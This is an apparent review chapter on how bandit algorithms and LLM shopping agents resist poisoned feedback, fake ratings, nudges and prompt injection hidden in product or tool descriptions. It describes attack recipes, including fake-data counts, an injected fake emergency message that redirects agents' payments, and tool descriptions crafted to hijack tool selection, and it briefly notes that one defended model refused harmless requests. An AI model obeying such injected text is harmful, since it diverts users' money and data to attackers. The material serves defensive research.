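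An operator rarely knows in advance whether preferences will be fixed or set by an adversary. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) offers one algorithm for both cases. Its regret grows with log T in the fixed case and with √(KT) in the adversarial case. Using the paper's constants for the fixed case, the regret bound for Transitive-Easy is about 9,500 over 2,000 rounds. An agent that paired the worst arm with itself every round would have a strong regret of only 1,636, so the bound is too loose to be informative for a task this short.

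### When the attacker sees the pair first

Random choices protect WIWR only because the attacker has to act before WIWR chooses a pair. A seller with fake accounts on a shopping site can often see which two products the site is comparing before deciding how to vote.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study this stronger attacker. He sees the pair and the true result, and decides whether to reverse it. C is the number of rounds in which he does so. The task is also contextual: a list of d numbers describes each option in its current context, and a weighted sum of these numbers gives the option's score r. The agent has to learn the weights. The chance that option a beats option b is

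P(a beats b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ),

where σ is a rising curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model is one example, with the logarithm of an arm's utility as its score.

Their algorithm, Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB), estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, meaning it looks for the values that make the reported results most probable. It doesn't count all results equally. Each duel gets an importance of

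w = min{ 1, α/u },

where u measures how uncertain the agent still is about a comparison of this kind, and α is a fixed threshold. With α = 0.1, a duel with u = 0.5 gets an importance of 0.2, while a duel with u = 0.1 or less counts in full.

A false report can do the most damage on an unfamiliar comparison, because few earlier results contradict it. The weighting limits this damage by keeping a comparison's importance times its uncertainty at or below α, so C false reports add at most αC to the estimate's margin of error. RCDB sets α in proportion to 1/C, which keeps this limit constant as C grows. But honest results from unfamiliar comparisons also count for less, so the agent learns from them more slowly.

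This gives a regret of order

(d√T + dC) / κ,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is there even with honest feedback, and the attack adds the second. Until C reaches about √T, the attack therefore doesn't change the order of the regret. √T is about 45 in a 2,000-round task and 1,000 in a million-round task. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general.

κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible comparisons, and it is small when some duels are very one-sided. In Transitive-Easy, the duel between arms 5 and 4 has a slope of 0.083, so 1/κ is at least 12. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a refined version of RCDB removes κ from the term with √T. It stays in the term with C because the attacker can save his false reports for one-sided duels.

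RCDB also requires C, or an upper limit on it, as an input. If the operator sets the limit too high, regret grows with the limit instead of the true number of false reports. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Di and colleagues cite a proof that some such choice is unavoidable against this attacker, because an algorithm that is nearly optimal with honest feedback can't also keep its regret low once C is a large enough multiple of √T. WIWR can work without a limit only because its attacker is weaker.

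Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *Dueling Bandit*, took the attacker's side. They attacked RUCB, the algorithm that Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues proposed, which compares arms by

upper estimate = share of wins + √( α ln t / N ).

Here N is the number of duels between the two arms, and t and α have the same roles as in UCB. An arm is a candidate for best arm as long as its upper estimate against every rival is at least one half. The second term grows slowly with t, so an arm that is no longer a candidate can become one again, whereas IF2 eliminates arms permanently.

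The attacker picks a target arm and changes results only when that arm is in the duel, so that it appears to win more than half the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the true preferences. Lyu and colleagues prove that RUCB then picks the target in all but about K² ln T rounds, while the number of changed results grows only as K ln T. Suppose the target is arm 4, the worst arm in Transitive-Easy, and the attacker reverses every duel it loses. With α = 0.51 and a 5 per cent risk of failure for each rival, their formula requires 41 duels with each of the four rivals, and about 128 reversals in total.

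The defence, Attack-Aware RUCB, raises every upper estimate by a margin that grows with A, the largest number of false results the operator expects. Its regret is of order K² ln T + A√(ln T), and with A = 0 the algorithm is the same as RUCB.

A similar margin would protect IF2. If A results are false, they can shift a share of wins by at most A/t after t duels, so IF2 could widen its interval by that amount. With A = 31, the attack that removed arm 5 after 44 duels would no longer work, because the added margin of 31/44 is already more than one half. But the match between arms 5 and 3 would take 482 duels instead of 236, even when none of the feedback is corrupted.

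### Adding fake results to real ones

An attacker needs access to a genuine result to reverse it. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that few attackers have this access. Someone who wants to promote a restaurant on a recommendation app can't overwrite thousands of customers' reviews, but can open fake accounts and add new ones. In *fake data injection*, the attacker adds invented records to the learner's history without changing the real ones. The invented records must look valid (for example, a rating must be between one and five stars), but the attacker can add them for any arm at any time.

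Zeng and colleagues study ordinary bandits with numeric rewards. When the learner uses UCB, the attacker waits until it has picked a rival of his target often enough, then adds just enough fake ratings at the lowest score to bring the rival's average down to a safe level. If the rival has 31 real ratings averaging four stars and the safe level is two, he needs 62 one-star ratings, because (31 × 4 + 62 × 1)/93 = 2.

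The extra ratings also make UCB appear to have tried the rival more often, which shrinks the bonus that normally leads it to retry a rarely chosen arm. Once the rival's average is low enough, UCB stops choosing it for a time that grows exponentially with the number of ratings recorded for it, so the effect of one batch of fake ratings can last for the whole task.

Zeng and colleagues measure the size of the attack by the number of fake records and by the total distance between the fake ratings and the arm's true average. In this example, if the rival's true average is four stars, these are 62 and 62 × 3 = 186. Both grow more slowly than the length of the task, while the learner picks the target in nearly every round. A second attack adds fake records in small batches at intervals, for sites that would notice a large batch. The method doesn't work if the target's own average is close to one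 star, because even minimum ratings can't push a rival far enough below it.

Zeng and colleagues don't cover duels, but a public voting site that accepts extra comparisons would have a similar weakness. An invented loss reduces an arm's lead by one, while reversing a win reduces it by two, so an attacker who can only add records needs about twice as many to undo the same lead. A system that accepts only one result for each duel it ordered would block the extra records, but the attacker could still lie in the duels he is asked to judge.

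### Training an agent against attackers

Robust algorithms depend on rules written in advance. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) instead trained an agent on many attacked tasks so that it would learn a suitable rule itself. They started from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which predicts the best arm from a history of choices and rewards. DPT uses this history to adapt to a new task without further training, much as a language model learns from its prompt.

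DPT shares its basic design with language models, but Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the four-layer bandit version from scratch for this one kind of task. It takes no instructions or product descriptions as input, and it receives numerical rewards rather than the results of duels.

In their model of the attack, the agent sees a false reward with probability q and the true reward r otherwise. In the basic version, a false reward for arm i is

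r + φ(i),

where φ(i) is an amount that the attacker has chosen for that arm. A penalty discourages him from making these amounts too large. This budget limits the size of each change, while q sets how many rewards are false. At q = 0.4, about 200 of the 500 rewards in a task are false, far more than √500, or about 22. In the theory of Di and colleagues, so many false results would outweigh everything else in the regret.

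DPT was first trained on tasks without attackers. Sasnauskas and colleagues then assigned a separate attacker to each of 200 tasks and trained the attackers and the agent together for 20 rounds, with the agent playing every task in each round. Each attacker adjusted its false rewards to reduce the agent's true reward, while the agent learned to predict the arm that was really best from a history containing those false rewards. The researchers call the result the Adversarially Trained DPT, or AT-DPT. For the final tests, they stopped training the agent and used attackers that had trained against a different copy of it.

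They compared AT-DPT with the original DPT, UCB and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence. They also included robust versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. Robust UCB discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards before taking the average. The table gives total regret over 500 rounds with five arms and q = 0.4. The arms' average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so picking at random would give a total regret of about 167.

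| Method | Attacker trained against it | Worst of six attackers | Random false rewards | Honest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 102.9 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 104.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT had much lower regret than the other methods under every trained attacker, including those trained against other methods. But when the attacker picked the amounts φ(i) at random, AT-DPT had the highest regret in the table, and Thompson sampling did better than AT-DPT when rewards were uncorrupted. AT-DPT's advantage over robust UCB was smaller when fewer rewards were corrupted. At q = 0.1, trained attackers raised AT-DPT's regret to about 14 and robust UCB's to about 19, and robust UCB did better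 with random corruption and with none. An operator who expects mostly accidental errors would have little reason to choose AT-DPT.

The robust algorithms did this well only after Sasnauskas and colleagues adjusted them. When robust Thompson sampling used the setting its theory recommends for a known amount of corruption, it lost about 84 on honest rewards at q = 0.1, nearly ten times as much as the ordinary version.

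The attackers in the table use a fixed amount for each arm. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained *adaptive* attackers, which take the agent's earlier choices into account. The next table shows how the methods did against both kinds. The attackers were trained against AT-DPT, and q was again 0.4.

| Method | Fixed attackers | Adaptive attackers | Honest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT trained on fixed attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
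| AT-DPT trained on adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Robust UCB | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 9.1 |

Training on fixed attackers gave no clear advantage over robust UCB against adaptive attackers. Training on adaptive attackers helped, but it raised regret when rewards were not corrupted. Results against adaptive attackers varied widely, with margins of error around 20 for most methods, so only large differences between those results are informative.

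Training has to include deliberate attacks, as AT-DPT's does. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the agent only on random false rewards, attackers built for DPT raised its regret to 40.3, compared with 24.1 for AT-DPT. Training also needs correct labels for the best arm. Replacing 30 per cent of these labels with the second-best arm raised AT-DPT's regret against its own attackers from 24.2 to 41.2.

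AT-DPT did best where the tasks had more structure to learn. In a version with ten arms, each described by two numbers, and rewards that followed a linear rule, its regret under attack was about 2.5, compared with about 35 for both the standard algorithm and its robust version. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT learns what uncorrupted tasks look like and can disregard rewards that don't fit.

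### What carries over to duels and language models

This explanation is a reason to doubt that the method would work as well for duels. A reward of −2 stands out when honest rewards average between 0 and 1, but a reversed duel looks exactly like an ordinary upset. Suppose an attacker controls each result with probability q and always reports a loss for the best arm. If its true chance of winning is p, its reported chance is (1 − q)p, which falls below one half when

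q > 1 − 1/(2p).

For arms 5 and 3, this happens at 30 per cent in Transitive-Easy and at only 10 per cent in Transitive-Hard. Above that level, arm 3 is the Condorcet winner in the reported preferences. No amount of training could teach an agent that arm 5 is better without other information about the arms or their preferences. Sasnauskas and colleagues' argument for AT-DPT also assumes that the false rewards leave enough information to identify the true averages.

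The false-history test provides indirect evidence of how corrupted feedback would affect general language models. If GPT-4 Turbo had duelled arm 5 ten times against each rival in Transitive-Easy, an attacker could have produced the same forty losses by reversing about 32 results. The summary in the prompt would have been identical, so the model would probably have got stuck in the same way. In practice, the attacker might need fewer reversals, since GPT-4 Turbo tends to stop choosing arms that lose their first duels.

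The test provides less evidence about errors that continue. With ten false defeats on record, arm 5 needs about 24 accurately reported duels to catch up with arm 3, but about 30 if a tenth of the later results are also wrong. An attacker who keeps reversing its wins can prevent it from ever catching up. Xia and colleagues reported all new results accurately, and AT-DPT is a different kind of model with a different kind of feedback. Neither experiment measures how often a general language model would still find the best arm if some of its duel results were false throughout the task.

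## How do sellers and other outsiders sway an agent through the text of the options?

A seller's description of his product is already part of the agent's prompt, so he can try to sway the agent by putting persuasive language or hidden commands in it. He doesn't need to falsify results or tamper with the history.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one-off choices. In several experiments the agent takes multiple steps before it chooses, such as clicking through a shop's pages, paying to uncover information, or searching a simulated market and exchanging messages with sellers. But it never returns to the same options and learns from the results of its earlier choices, as it would in a dueling task. The experiments can therefore show how far a piece of text shifts one choice, but not whether later evidence would correct the error.

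### Defaults and suggestions in a paid game

A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that makes one choice more likely without removing the others. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested several nudges in a game that other researchers had built for people. The player sees a table of prizes and baskets. Each prize is worth a known number of points, and each basket holds between zero and ten of each prize, but these quantities are hidden. The player can give up a few points to uncover each cell before choosing one basket. Choosing blindly earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

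Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the game, and the newest was o3-mini. In the first test, the game offered one basket as the default, which the player could accept or decline. People ended up with that basket 51 per cent of the time without the offer and 88 per cent with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it every time it was the default. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about 90 per cent of the time, close to the rate for people.

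Taking the default was often wise because it was the basket with the most prizes in total. Accepting it raised GPT-4o Mini's score from 143 points to 180, slightly above the human average of 175. But an agent that accepts every default will also accept a bad one, so whoever sets the default controls the agent's choice.

In the second test, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number for free. In one printed example, the recommended basket held eight of a prize worth 19 points. Those eight total 152 points, more than the average value of a whole basket, so a sensible player would be tempted. Eight of a prize worth one point would be a much weaker reason to choose the basket, although the message would be worded the same way. When the suggestion came at the start, people followed it 37 per cent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 per cent. GPT-4o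 matched people at 171 points without suggestions but earned less than 159 with them.

The suggestion's effect depended on its timing. When it came after the player had picked a basket, people switched 34 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for o3-mini and 13 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most of the other models still switched more often than people did.

The third nudge reduced the points needed to uncover a cell in one prize's row from three to one, which influences what the agent learns before it chooses. People usually started with that row too, but when it was a poor place to look, they held back from it more than any of the models did.

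Cherep and colleagues then tried to make the models steadier. Asking them to reason step by step changed little. Showing them finished games by human players made some models search more like people, but they remained too sensitive to the nudges.

### One sentence under a product's name

Adding a sentence to a product listing is closer to what a real seller can do. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built software that changes a web page before the agent sees it, and used it to test 17 models on 50 pairs of similar products in a simulated shop. In each trial, the agent looked at two product pages and put one product in the cart. In some trials, the software added a sentence under one product's name, such as a claim that it was a best seller.

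The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. "Matched" means the two products had the same rating, or the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings matched | Viewed first | Extra sentence | Extra sentence, ratings and prices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
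| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | −2.0 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | −10.0 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 4.0 | 9.9 | not tested |

Many models seem to compare ratings first, then prices if the ratings are equal, and to let the extra sentence decide if the prices are equal too. With GPT-5, for example, the sentence added 13 points when the products differed and 53 when they didn't. A seller with a slightly inferior product therefore gains more from such a sentence than one with a clearly bad product, and the user loses less when the agent picks the slightly inferior one.

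GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the nudging sentences because it almost always chose the option it had viewed first, so its score of 0.5 doesn't show good judgment. Low sensitivity to nudges is reassuring only in an agent that responds to ratings and prices.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people. This is true of the average effect across all four features, which was about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models, but it is less clear for the sentences alone. People saw only the unmatched products, and on those products nine of the 17 models responded to the sentences less than people did. The largest effects on models came from matched products, for which there is no human figure. The human sample was also small, with 30 participants making 50 choices each, and only the effect of the sentences was statistically significant.

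On average across the models, the most effective sentence claimed that the review site Wirecutter had named the product its top pick. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second. If these claims are true, acting on them is reasonable, since the first is evidence of quality and the second is a large discount. But the agents couldn't check either claim, and a seller can write both even when they are false.

A one-sentence description of the user strongly affected the choices of the six models that received one. The extra sentences had almost no influence when the description presented the user as distrusting expert recommendations. If the user was instead described as valuing them highly, the agents followed the sentences almost every time, and price and rating had little effect. Stating the user's priorities is therefore an easy way to protect against an irrelevant claim, but the agents treated a mild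 preference as if nothing else mattered.

### Newer models and more reasoning

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) took an experiment that had been run on people and repeated it with six newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a smaller model from each of the same companies. The agents used a browser to buy groceries, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. In some runs, the shop had already selected one product. In others, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was the favoured one in half the runs, so an agent unaffected by the nudge would choose the favoured product half the time.

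| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning made the agents somewhat less likely to accept the default, mostly because of the larger models, and slightly more likely to follow the label, mostly because of the smaller ones. A preselected box gives a careful reader no reason to prefer the product, but a claim about customer satisfaction looks like a reason, so asking an agent to reason harder may lead it to give the claim more weight and make it easier to persuade.

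The task gave the agents little else to base a choice on, so these percentages are less alarming than they look. The user had asked only for the "preferred product" in each category and had mentioned no budget or taste. Between two cartons of milk, choosing the one with happier customers is sensible. The experiment shows that current models still follow nudges when nothing else separates the options. Neither product was worse, so the experiment didn't test whether a label would make them choose a worse one.

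### What a claim is worth in money

A price difference gives the agent something to lose. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In symbols, if S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at a premium of g, then

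price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

Raising the price of the option that carries a claim reveals differences between claims that look equally strong at equal prices. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose headphones described as "our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" every time, and headphones with an extra neutral sentence nearly every time. But it stopped choosing the headphones with the neutral sentence when they cost 2 per cent more, and the ones with the best-seller claim only when they cost 12.9 per cent more, or about $17 on a $130 product.

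The table gives the price-equivalents, in per cent, of four claims about headphones. It includes Jev, the decision model that returns a choice without writing text.

| Model | Best seller, 10,000 customers | Number one, 100,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts | Only a few left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
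| Claude Haiku | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Jev | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The sentence "Only a few left" was worth almost nothing, though GPT-4o chose the product with it 95 per cent of the time when prices were equal. Claude Sonnet avoided that product, choosing it 19 per cent of the time. An expert recommendation for a coffee machine was worth 21.6 per cent when it came from suitable experts, but 1.9 per cent when it came from audio experts.

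A low figure can mean that the model gives the claim little weight or that it is very sensitive to price. Claude Sonnet favored the product with the experts' recommendation at equal prices but dropped it as soon as it cost slightly more. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with either of the two best-seller claims at more than double the price, mainly because it hardly reacted to price. The cause doesn't change what the user pays, but it matters to an operator because an instruction to keep costs down could limit what a seller gains from a claim without making the model any better at judging whether the claim is true.

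Part of each premium may be justified, since popularity is some evidence of quality. That can't justify the premium in one test, where both listings gave the same information in different words. One described the product as kept by nine out of ten buyers, and the other as returned by one in ten. GPT-4o still paid up to 22.3 per cent more for the positive wording. The figure for Claude Sonnet was 7.6 per cent, while Llama-3.3-70B and Jev were unaffected.

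Sellers can also combine claims. In a test on GPT-4o, Buecheler and colleagues found that the combined effect of popularity, expert support and scarcity was roughly the sum of their separate effects. The test used only six pairs of products, so it could have missed moderate interactions between the claims. Most of the models tested are now old, and premiums changed by up to about eight percentage points when the researchers reworded the task, so the ranking of the claims is more reliable than any single number.

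### Badges and better descriptions

Real shops show more than two products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) put eight on each page and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings, number of reviews and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one product per page. The researchers estimated a coefficient β for every feature. If a product's original chance of being chosen is p, a badge changes it to

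p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β).

A "Sponsored" badge reduced a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to about 8 or 9 per cent. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised it to 24 per cent for Claude, 20 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 43 per cent for Gemini. People respond to advertising and shop endorsements in much the same way. Raising the same product's average rating by 0.1 increased its chance to between 15 and 20 per cent, so fake reviews may help a dishonest seller more than anything he writes himself.

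In the running example, the same coefficients are large enough to change which arm is best. Suppose a language model decides each duel in Transitive-Easy by reading the arms' descriptions, and arm 3 has the "Overall Pick" badge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the badge multiplies arm 3's utility of 0.4 by e^β. If the effects are the same with two options as with eight, the results of the duels are as follows.

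| Judge | Factor e^β | Arm 3's apparent utility | Chance that arm 3 beats arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 1 | 0.40 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.23 | 0.89 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.89 | 1.15 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.67 | 2.67 | 73% |

With Claude or Gemini as the judge, arm 3 becomes the Condorcet winner, and more duels only increase the apparent certainty of the wrong answer. With Gemini as the judge, IF2 would discard arm 5 after about 210 duels. Arm 4's apparent utility would still be below 1 for all three judges if it had the badge, so the badge could promote a decent product but not the worst one. None of this would happen if a real user tried both products and reported the winner.

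Sellers write their own product descriptions, and Allouah and colleagues tested whether rewriting them would sway shopping agents. They gave a separate language model a product's features, a screenshot of the page and every product's market share, and asked it to write a more appealing description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the shopping agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the most effective one, for a phone cover, raised its share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

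A truthful rewrite is ordinary marketing, and blocking it would be hard to justify. Its benefit may be short-lived, though. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choices shifted considerably even though the products stayed the same. A seller who tunes his text to one model has to start again after an update, and a user may get a different product without knowing why.

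### Markets where the sellers answer back

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, let agents act for both sides. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating. It searches the market, asks restaurants' agents for details, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the order meets every requirement, so

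utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is one if everything matches and zero otherwise. An agent that pays the wrong restaurant leaves its customer with a loss.

The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, then let some businesses use false awards, invented reviews or frightening claims about competitors in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these claims. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to the dishonest businesses. These results are more encouraging than those for matched products, probably because the agents had concrete requirements to check, such as whether a restaurant had parking, and a false award does little to make up for failing one.

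All the models usually accepted the first offer that arrived. When three businesses were identical, the models chose the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 chose later offers most often, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13 per cent. A business can exploit this by answering faster than its rivals, without writing anything misleading. Software could remove the advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order.

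Several models served customers worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Customers' total utility fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses. A seller might exploit this by posting many near-identical listings, although Bansal and colleagues didn't test that.

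### Commands hidden in a description

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. If the operator asks for the cheapest suitable hotel, nothing in the form of the text forces the model to treat only that request, and not a hotel's description of itself, as a command. A seller can add text that imitates an instruction from the operator or the system and tells the agent to choose the seller's product, and people visiting the page may never see that text.

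Researchers use the term *preference manipulation attack* for text in an option that is meant to make an agent choose it. Buecheler and colleagues summarise earlier work in which such text made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit those of competitors. The attacks worked more often when their wording overlapped with the user's request. Each seller gains by attacking if the others don't, but as more sellers attack, the assistant recommends all their products less.

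*Magentic Marketplace* compared two prompt injection attacks. The milder one was an instruction to customers' agents to choose the attacker's business first. The stronger one was a fake emergency message containing false claims about rival businesses and an instruction not to contact them. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were very vulnerable, and injections often redirected all their payments to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again resisted nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted ordinary persuasion well, was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger attack in the restaurant market.

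The stronger attack combined a command with lies about competitors, so its success doesn't show which part persuaded the agent. The attack texts were also fixed in advance. A real seller could try many versions on a public assistant and keep the one that worked, so a model may be less safe than its resistance to these two texts suggests.

Agents face the same problem when they choose tools. An agent with access to thousands of tools usually runs a search to produce a shortlist, and the language model then picks from it by reading the descriptions. An attacker's tool has to get through both steps, so Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, wrote descriptions in two parts, one to match likely searches and one to persuade the model to pick the tool. On one collection of tools, GPT-4o picked the attacker's tool about 97 per cent of the time.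 This can do more harm than a bad purchase, because the chosen tool may receive the user's data.

### Defences that separate instructions from data

One defence trains the model to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the operator's instructions first, the user's second and anything in a web page or a tool's output last. The model learned to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. The training improved its resistance to attacks by up to 63 per cent in their tests, but the model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

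Another approach is to mark the untrusted text without changing the model. For example, software might put a special character between the words of a product description, and the operator instructs the model in its prompt never to obey text marked this way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), who call this *spotlighting*, reduced the success rate of their attacks on GPT models from more than 50 per cent to below 2 per cent, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

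Both methods still rely on the model to respect the boundary, and an attacker can search for text that makes it fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, including spotlighting, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers had more attempts and computing power than a typical seller would have. But any seller can copy a text that works, so the difficulty of finding one offers only limited protection.

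CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), doesn't depend on the model's obedience. It works in three steps:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the whole task.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a price. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and blocks actions that break the operator's rules, such as sending private data to a seller.

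In CaMeL, the model that writes the program never sees a hotel's description, so a command in the description can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with injected commands, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose next step depends on what a document says.

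Protecting the plan doesn't fully protect a choice. The program can find the cheapest hotel by collecting all the prices and picking the lowest, but to find the nicest it has to ask the second model which description sounds best. That model reads the sellers' text, so a hidden command can still affect its answer and make the program book the attacker's hotel without changing the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues say their design doesn't cover attacks that change only the content of an answer. Having the second model read each description separately would stop one hotel's text from affecting another's score, but a hotel could still inflate its own.

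### Why a false description gets through

Even if the separation worked perfectly and an agent never obeyed a seller's instructions, it would still be right to consider the seller's product descriptions, because they exist to inform the choice. If a description called a pair of headphones the number one best seller with over 100,000 customers, GPT-4o would pay about 21 per cent more for them, whether or not the claim was true.

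An agent can reject a seller's command without knowing anything about the product, because sellers have no authority to give it commands. Software can therefore identify such a command by tracking the source of each piece of text. Marking or ranking text by source can't reveal that a seller's claim is false, however, because sellers are entitled to make claims in their listings and the problem is that the claim doesn't match the facts.

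A seller facing an agent that is well defended against commands can therefore use a description instead. Rather than telling the agent to choose his hotel, he can write that inspectors have closed the hotel next door. This may have the same effect without giving the agent an instruction to refuse.

Stopping sellers from swaying agents with claims about sales, ratings or recommendations takes evidence from someone else. A shop could supply sales figures and ratings from its own records and leave sellers' claims about them out of the descriptions that agents read. An agent could check a claimed Wirecutter recommendation on Wirecutter's site. Both checks take time, and neither covers vague praise such as "a popular choice". In the price tests, though, such praise was worth at most about 2 per cent to any model.

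Duels can provide further evidence if someone who has used both products decides them. The seller of arm 4 in Transitive-Easy can call it the best in the world, but it will still lose nearly all of its duels with arm 5. If a language model decides the duels by reading the descriptions, it counts the same false claim as evidence in each one.

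## How can one test whether an agent's choices are robust?

The experiments described so far measure robustness in units that are hard to compare, such as regret, market share and the price premium an agent will pay. Most of them also test only one kind of false information. A tester can judge a dueling agent by running it many times on a task with a known best arm, with and without an attack, and comparing the runs. Transitive-Easy suits this test because its gaps are known and IF2's behaviour on it is easy to calculate.

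The test has six steps:

1. For each random seed, fix the results of all possible duels in advance.
2. On every seed, run the agent twice with an honest prompt and once with an attack. Use about 60 seeds.
3. Give a classical algorithm the same false information.
4. Repeat the runs with neutral names for the arms, and again with a valid change of goal.
5. Increase the size of the attack until the agent fails, and let an attacker tune his attack on separate seeds.
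6. Report the regret, the flipped choices, the time to recover and the final choice, with margins of error.

### Runs that differ only in the attack

A *seed* is the number from which software generates a run's random events, so two runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers. In a dueling task, an attacked agent soon picks different pairs, so those numbers would be used for different duels and could give different results. To prevent this, the tester can prepare a separate list of random numbers between 0 and 1 for each pair of arms. When arms 5 and 3 meet for the nth time, arm 5 wins if the nth number on their list is below 0.714, its probability of beating arm 3. Their seventh duel then has the same result in both runs, whatever the agent chose before it.

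A model's answers can vary even when the same task is repeated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Rounding differences and changing server load can cause this variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a benchmark score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.68 over three runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

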